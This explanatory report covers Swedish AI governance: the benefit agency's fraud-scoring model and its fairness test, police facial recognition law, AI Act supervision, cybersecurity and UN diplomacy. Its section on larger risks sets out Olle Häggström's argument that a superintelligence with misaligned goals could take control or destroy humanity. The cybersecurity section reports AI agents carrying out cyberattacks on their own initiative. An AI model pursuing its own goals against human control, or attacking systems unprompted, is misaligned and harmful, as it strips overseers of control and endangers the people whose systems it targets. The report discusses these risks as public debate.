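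Lighthouse Reports ran Försäkringskassan's own fairness test on the 2017 data. A group fails the first step if its share among the people flagged is double or half its share in the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to a second step, which tests precision, and those that fail again are referred to the legal department. University graduates failed the first step because the model picked so few of them. No group failed the second step, so the model would have stayed in use. Under the test's limits, the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men.

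The agency justified the programme by estimating that it wrongly pays out SEK 1.3 billion a year in this benefit, including SEK 800 million to people who cheat on purpose. The estimate came from a random sample in which caseworkers looked for wrongly paid days but did not investigate intent. The agency counted two or more wrong days as fraud, which made nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been about 6 per cent. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases and reported 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Intent is hard to prove, so the few convictions do not show that fraud was rare, but the SEK 800 million figure is still a guess.

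### Warnings, and a case closed without a ruling

The government had ample warning. A state committee on privacy called the practice "citizen profiling" in 2016, ISF criticised the model in 2018, and Försäkringskassan's data protection officer questioned its legality in 2020. After the investigation came out on 27 November 2024, Amnesty demanded that the agency stop using the system immediately, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. In a February 2025 answer to parliament (Riksdagen, 2025), the responsible minister assumed that Försäkringskassan was applying the law correctly and said that people who felt discriminated against could complain to the Equality Ombudsman. The right to complain is a poor remedy for people who do not know that a model has scored them.

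IMY opened a case in June 2025, and its letter to Försäkringskassan, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse article. Försäkringskassan replied in September that it had taken the model out of use a little over a month earlier and did not plan to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November 2025 because the processing had ended. Its two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), contains no finding on whether the model had been legal. Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model in order to assess it against the AI Act, and that absence data from employers would now help it find errors.

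Twelve years of scoring parents ended without a ruling that other agencies could follow. The state wants more data analysis of this kind. An inquiry has proposed that Försäkringskassan develop its use of data against errors and cheating. The national human rights institute welcomed better data handling but warned of poor transparency and discriminatory results (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter's *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro (SOU 2025:108)*). In July 2026 the government appointed another inquiry, into how authorities may use personal data to prevent wrongful payments (Regeringen's *Utredning ska se över myndigheters möjligheter att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026)). Försäkringskassan is also to advise other public bodies on law and ethics through the AI workshop.

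IMY may get another chance to rule, because in November 2026 it began to examine the Public Employment Service's use of AI to assess which jobseekers should get help through the Rusta och matcha programme. IMY will look at whether this use breaks the law and whether jobseekers have been told about it, according to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026).

### Facial recognition at school and in the police

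IMY has been stricter about facial recognition. In 2019, when it was still called the Data Inspection Board, it fined the upper-secondary school board in Skellefteå SEK 200,000, Sweden's first fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A school there had used facial recognition cameras for three weeks to register the attendance of 22 pupils. The school board said the pupils had consented, but the regulator rejected this because pupils depend on their school and cannot freely refuse. It also found that the school could take attendance in less intrusive ways and that the school board had not properly assessed the risks beforehand.

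In 2021 the privacy regulator IMY fined the Police Authority SEK 2.5 million. Some officers had used Clearview AI without their employer's approval. This American service compares a photo with billions of images collected from the internet. IMY found that the police had processed biometric data unlawfully, had made no impact assessment and had failed to control what their staff were doing. It ordered them to train staff and to inform the people concerned where secrecy rules allowed.

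The school's trial and the police use of Clearview had both ended when IMY decided on the fines. IMY could therefore have ruled on Försäkringskassan's model as well, but it chose not to spend more time on the case.

Police can now search for faces in live camera footage. The AI Act generally bans this in public places but lets member states make narrow exceptions, and the Riksdag did so with an act that took effect on 1 July 2026. The conditions are in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026). Police must be looking for a specific person, and the search must be absolutely necessary. That person must be one of the following:

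- a suspected victim of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- a missing person who may be the victim of a crime
- someone who poses an imminent threat to another person's life or safety
- a suspect in, or someone convicted of, certain serious crimes that can lead to at least four years in prison

A court decides on permits for investigating or prosecuting a crime, and a prosecutor decides on permits for preventing a crime or finding a convicted person. Each permit covers a named purpose and area and lasts at most one month. In urgent cases police can start without a permit but must apply for one within 24 hours, and if the permit is refused they must stop and delete the data. Police must normally notify a person they have identified or located in a criminal investigation, although secrecy can delay or ultimately prevent the notice. The act does not give other people who pass the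 camera a right to be notified.

The government argued that the technology collects nothing new, because the cameras are already filming, and that it can do in seconds what takes investigators days or weeks. The first argument is weak, because footage of a crowd becomes a different kind of information once a computer can pick out one person in it. The government itself accepted that the searches restrict the rights of potentially very many people. *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, a report by the justice committee (Justitieutskottet), records that the Left Party and the Greens wanted a time limit and an evaluation, and that the Centre Party, which has since joined the government, wanted parliament to reject the bill. Neither proposal passed.

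Police were due to start using real-time AI facial recognition in Malmö in the autumn, according to Gräsberg's *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2026). They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights. A duty to register the systems in an EU database will take effect on a date the government chooses (Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026)). The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) has supervised this police use since 1 July, under Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2007:975) med instruktion för Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten* (2026).

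### Supervision under the AI Act

The AI Act required every member state to name its supervisors by August 2025. Sweden's inquiry delivered its proposals two months after that deadline. It proposed that PTS lead a group of eleven market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems and can act against breaches. Seven of the eleven would have covered products such as machinery, toys, lifts and leisure boats (Slottner 2025, *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen*).

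On 4 June 2026 the government settled for a smaller group of five competent bodies, four of them market surveillance authorities, and left out the seven product authorities (Regeringen, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen*, 2026).

| Body | Main tasks |
| --- | --- |
| PTS | Public benefits, education, employment, critical infrastructure, emergency calls, radio equipment and most transparency rules |
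| IMY | Biometrics, law enforcement, migration, courts, democratic processes, part of credit scoring and most banned uses |
| Finansinspektionen, the financial regulator | Credit scoring within its remit, and the pricing of life and health insurance |
| Medical Products Agency | Medical devices, and approval of the organisations that assess them |
| Swedac, the accreditation agency | Approval of other organisations that assess AI systems |

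PTS would therefore supervise a system like Försäkringskassan's under the AI Act, and IMY would still check its use of personal data under the GDPR. The Act's high-risk category covers systems that authorities use to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Försäkringskassan might argue that its model falls outside this category because it only selects claims for checking and does not decide on benefits. But the Act's exception for minor preparatory tasks does not apply to systems that profile people. PTS would probably have the stronger case, but no court has settled the question.

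In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Most of the duties, including those for systems used in benefits, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Council of the European Union attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and governance arrangements, and Sweden's supervisors were among those set up late. Kristersson had called for a delay. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a later deadline, August 2030, for systems that public authorities already use.

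The bans and the transparency rules already apply. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable label. Services already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the labels, according to Hannasdotter (2026) in *2 december*.

At the start of December 2026, Sweden apparently still had no supplementary law setting out sanctions under the AI Act. The inquiry had proposed one, to take effect on 2 August 2026, that would have let supervisors issue orders, reprimands and fines. The AI Act lets each country decide whether public authorities can be fined, and the proposal allowed this, except for courts in their judicial work. Without such a law, PTS can question an agency and point out faults, but it probably cannot fine the agency for breaking the AI Act. IMY can fine authorities up to SEK 10 million under the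 data protection rules.

The government's assignment to the five bodies runs only until 31 December 2026, and Hannasdotter reported on the first of the month that this was still the end date for PTS. There was no sign of an extension. Unless ministers extend or replace the June decision, PTS will lose its task of supervising AI in benefits, schools and hiring on that date. IMY will continue to supervise police facial recognition in any case, because the government wrote that task into the agency's standing instruction.

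## How does Sweden treat the larger risks of AI, at home and abroad?

PTS and IMY check whether AI systems treat individuals lawfully. Some Swedish researchers and campaigners fear that AI more capable than people could take control of society or wipe out humanity. The government has said little about that danger and has put most of its effort into countering cyberattacks and into defence. The EU supervises the most powerful models.

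### Olle Häggström's argument

Olle Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers, is the best-known Swede warning of such a catastrophe from within Sweden. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he surveyed several technologies that could do enormous harm, including AI, and argued that scientists should study the dangers before pressing ahead. *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines", 2021) covers only AI and is written for general readers. Both books build on the work of Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). The Norwegian weekly Morgenbladet gave Häggström six pages in November 2026, as he noted in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet* (2026).

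He set out the current version of his argument for a broad audience in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), first published in the Swedish magazine Opulens. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems may within a few years become as good at developing AI as the best human researchers.
2. An AI company could then put hundreds of thousands or millions of them to work. Progress could speed up so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives within months.
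3. Humans would no longer be the most capable species, and their future would depend on what the machines were trying to achieve.
4. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it. An AI system can know a great deal about human values without acting on them.
5. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals people want, which researchers call the alignment problem. A superintelligence with other goals could destroy humanity simply by using the world's resources for something else.

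His conclusion is that nobody should build superintelligence before solving the alignment problem.

The first two steps are forecasts, and recent evidence has strengthened his case for them. In a lecture in Lund in May 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, Häggström cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how long a software task AI could manage, counted in the time a human expert would need. That length had grown from seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months, and he thought the growth was speeding up. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

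The fourth step, that almost any goal can go with high intelligence, is a theoretical claim and is not enough to support the conclusion. If it is true, a superintelligence could be dangerous or harmless, and the likelihood of each depends on how training shapes a system's goals. Häggström answers that nobody can yet control this well enough. He cites the way humans treat pigs and chickens as a warning of what a more capable species may do to a weaker one.

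In the Lund lecture, Häggström also described a slower way for humans to lose control. He mentioned a study in which doctors who used an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone. If that becomes common, doctors will remain formally responsible for decisions they have good reason not to change. Competition will push companies and authorities in other fields to take people out of decisions too, until humans no longer govern in any real sense. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or a hostile machine. It would also weaken assurances like Försäkringskassan's that a human always has the final word.

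Even a small risk from advanced AI would be too much for Häggström. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a bridge that has begun to open, with a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sensible passenger would decline. The passenger is at least asked, but in the Opulens essay Häggström complains that a few thousand developers in Northern California are risking the lives of eight billion people.

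In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He told GU Journal, the University of Gothenburg's magazine, that a pause would not be enough but could give legislation time to catch up. In Lund he called for an "emergency brake" on the most powerful systems, and in 2026 he called for strong intervention by legislators. These demands are directed at the whole world more than at Sweden, which has no leading AI company. He accepts that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes it difficult to slow development.

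### His Swedish critics

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where Häggström is also a researcher, rejects the first steps. In a video for the institute, she argued that nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to do to build something smarter than humans, because if people knew, they would have done it already. She therefore called the idea "purely speculative" and saw no rational basis for concern.

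Häggström replied in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that her argument would rule out worrying about any technology that does not yet exist. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By her reasoning, Szilard and Einstein had no good reason to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939. The reply succeeds against her argument as she stated it, but it does not show that superintelligence is close. On that question, Häggström refers readers to technical research on whether AI can speed up its own development.

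Others argue that language models only predict the next word or multiply matrices, and so are not intelligent at all. Häggström responds that Einstein's brain consisted of atoms, none of which could think. This refutes the claim that simple parts can never produce intelligence, but it does not show how far today's methods will go.

Devdatt Dubhashi of Chalmers and Shalom Lappin of the University of Gothenburg raised an older objection in *AI Dangers: Imagined and Real* (2017), arguing that superintelligence was a remote prospect and that the effects of AI on jobs and society deserved attention first. The same disagreement divides researchers internationally. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". In Sweden they compete for a small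 amount of political attention. But some faults, such as secrecy and officials who do not question the computer, affect both a parent wrongly investigated over a benefit and a society that has handed its decisions to machines.

Adam Cwejman, political editor of the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten, takes the risk seriously but doubts that anyone can stop the AI race. In a podcast with Häggström, he listed the political and commercial obstacles to stopping it and concluded that "the die is cast; now we must wait for the outcome". Häggström answered that nobody had yet tried to overcome those obstacles.

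### PauseAI and the groups around it

PauseAI Sweden belongs to an international movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants Swedish politicians to work for a treaty that would stop companies from training more powerful general AI systems until they can do so safely and under democratic control. Its members have demonstrated in Stockholm, written opinion pieces and contacted politicians. It is a small volunteer association with far less reach than Sweden's environmental organisations.

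Some people interested in these risks came to them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It has a national organisation in Sweden and student groups at several universities. Stockholm AI Safety brings together people who want to work on the technical and political problems. Häggström spoke there in April 2026, according to his newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity*. The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financier László Szombatfalvy set up in 2012, has funded work on global catastrophic risks, including a 2015 report that listed AI among twelve threats to civilisation.

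Their concerns have also reached more established bodies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) published *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid*, an essay by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who spent many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg urges Swedish decision-makers to take the AI companies' own warnings seriously and plan for radical change.

### The institute that Sweden did not get

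The AI Commission gave existential risk about half a page in its Roadmap. It accepted that much more general and capable AI might arrive, in some people's view "perhaps already within the next few years", and described the fear that such systems could pursue their own goals. It also repeated the objection that a pause in AI development would favour malicious actors, who would ignore it. It wrote that concerns about existential risk had to be taken into account, but regretted that parts of the debate had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability". It gave no estimate of that probability and cited no study to support the claim.

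This sits awkwardly with the Commission's demand that work on AI risks rest on evidence. It did, however, propose a body that could have supplied some. A Swedish institute for AI security would have been an independent authority near KTH in Stockholm, with SEK 30 million a year and a research fund of SEK 50 million. The Swedish word *säkerhet* means both safety and security, and the institute would have covered both. Its tasks would have included:

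- researching the risks of AI and publishing a yearly report on the most important ones
- saying so when a feared risk turned out to be imaginary or exaggerated
- writing guidelines for safe development and use
- cooperating with similar institutes abroad and with the large AI companies

The Commission also wanted the institute to be able to host a laboratory for testing AI systems. The budget of SEK 30 million a year was modest compared with the £100 million Britain used to start the task force that became its own institute. Still, it would have paid for a couple of dozen specialists, enough to follow the research and give ministers independent advice.

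The 2026 Strategy does not mention the institute. It covers loss of control in part of one sentence, which lists "future existential risks" with inappropriate use and effects on work as concerns that "need to be taken seriously". The next sentences are about guidance for individuals on using AI securely, and about libraries and public education. Better information may calm unfounded fears, but it will not reduce the danger if those fears are justified.

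### Cyberattacks and defence

The government has been much more active on AI and cybersecurity. Its July 2026 assignment to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency FRA, also made the centre Sweden's contact point for companies that develop advanced models. The government explained in *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026) that new models find software flaws much faster than before. This can help defenders repair their systems, but it also gives them less time before someone exploits a flaw. The centre had to report orally by 13 November and propose next steps that fitted within its planned budget.

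In September the government also told FRA to start a pilot scheme that uses AI to help protect essential services, with support from the Armed Forces. The scheme is modelled on Britain's Cyber Shield, a plan for partly autonomous AI systems that detect and handle attacks. The Swedish pilot could, for example, search authorities' systems for weaknesses and test their defences. *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten* (2026) requires FRA to deliver its final report by 29 January 2027 and gives it no extra money for the task. Carl-Oskar Bohlin, then minister for civil defence, had said in July that the government was already making a "billion-krona investment" in cybersecurity, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NCSC receives mandate to coordinate cybersecurity linked to AI*.

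Events soon seemed to justify the assignments. Finansinspektionen began to examine how banks protect themselves against attacks by advanced AI models, according to Realtid's *FI granskar bankernas skydd mot AI-hotet* (2026). At the end of November, the incident response team CERT-SE passed on a warning about Artex, an open-source tool that connects AI models to hacking software. Attackers abroad had used it against energy, finance and health care. In *AI-assisterade cyberangrepp och vikten av grundläggande cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026), CERT-SE advised organisations to prepare to take drastic measures at short notice, because such attacks move fast. IVA's *AI-drivna cyberhot* (2026), an engineering academy report written in close dialogue with the NCSC, had similarly concluded in June that the main task is to shorten the time between when a risk appears and when organisations respond.

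Most of this work assumes a human attacker, but Realtid reported that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on their own initiative several times in recent months. A bank would defend itself in much the same way against either. The July decision does not give the NCSC power to inspect models before release or to stop them.

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, and the government calls AI a strategic resource for the country's defence. It wants AI to help monitor a large and thinly populated territory, and civilian and military researchers to work together more. In 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent control a Gripen E fighter in test flights over the Baltic, with a pilot on board who could take over. The AI Commission found it problematic that international law still had no clear rules on weapons that can kill without a human decision. The Government Offices of Sweden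 stress that Swedish systems must work with those of the EU and NATO, and do not discuss such weapons in the Strategy's section on defence.

### The prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used AI tools, including ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the opposite. Aftonbladet attacked him in an editorial, and Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple matters could lead to overconfidence in it. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she told Dagens Nyheter. Other critics worried about what information he might be giving to foreign companies. His spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information went into the tools and that Kristersson used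 them only for rough guidance.

The reply addressed secrecy better than influence. A company abroad can change a chatbot's answers without anyone in Stockholm noticing. Prime ministers have always been able to ask advisers for a contrary view, and using a chatbot for this is not obviously worse, but colleagues know who the advisers are and can question them.

### The AI Act in Brussels

Sweden chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, in the first half of 2023. The governments had agreed on a common position on the AI Act in December 2022, under the Czech presidency. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and the Swedish presidency opened negotiations with Parliament that evening. Spain took over the presidency on 1 July and reached a political agreement with Parliament in December.

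Sweden's contribution was to prepare the governments' side and start the talks. A presidency negotiates for all the member states and cannot simply press its own views. The hard questions, including live facial recognition and the duties of companies behind models like the one in ChatGPT, were still open when Sweden's presidency ended.

Two years later, in June 2025, Kristersson called for a pause in the law, telling the Riksdag's committee on EU affairs that it was confusing for rules to take effect before the common standards existed. He also feared that some AI services would not reach the European market. He had a practical point, since companies would have had to prove that they met requirements whose technical details nobody had settled. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

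The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control under the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. These rules are the closest thing to binding protection against the risks Häggström describes, and Sweden has them through its EU membership.

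### The Global Digital Compact

Sweden had a more prominent role at the UN, where it co-led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The president of the General Assembly normally appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators for such talks, often one from a rich country and one from a developing country. They consult governments, companies and civil society and write the drafts, but they cannot impose a text, so they look for wording that no large group will block. Sweden's first partner was Rwanda, which Zambia later replaced. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia published the first full draft in April 2024 and revised it several times that summer.

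Governments disagreed about several basic questions. Western countries wanted strong language on human rights and wanted companies, engineers and civil society to keep their role in running the internet. Russia, China and some others wanted governments to have more control. Many developing countries asked for money, technology and a real say over AI, while the United States and others were wary of new UN bodies. The co-facilitators circulated a draft that would have been accepted unless a government objected by a deadline, but some did.

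The General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. At the last moment, Russia proposed amending the Pact to address non-interference in countries' internal affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

AI governance is one of the Compact's five objectives. Governments agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and to help poorer countries build their own capacity. They set no limits on what companies may develop. But for a small country like Sweden, a shared scientific assessment could replace some of the work of the institute it never set up.

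Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided that the panel would have 40 members and publish a yearly report, and that the dialogue would take place in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only civilian AI. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. American opposition will make it harder to turn the panel's findings into common rules.

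### Neighbours and summits

Sweden works with the other Nordic and Baltic countries, mostly to get more companies and authorities to use AI. AI Sweden takes part in New Nordics AI, a joint centre that the Nordic Council of Ministers helps to fund. The countries also share an interest in language models for small languages and often take similar positions in Brussels.

Sweden has played a minor part in the international AI summits. It did not sign the declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, although 28 countries and the EU did. It did sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, which was mainly about open, inclusive and sustainable AI. Häggström called that summit a low point, because leaders swept safety aside and competed over how many billions to invest.
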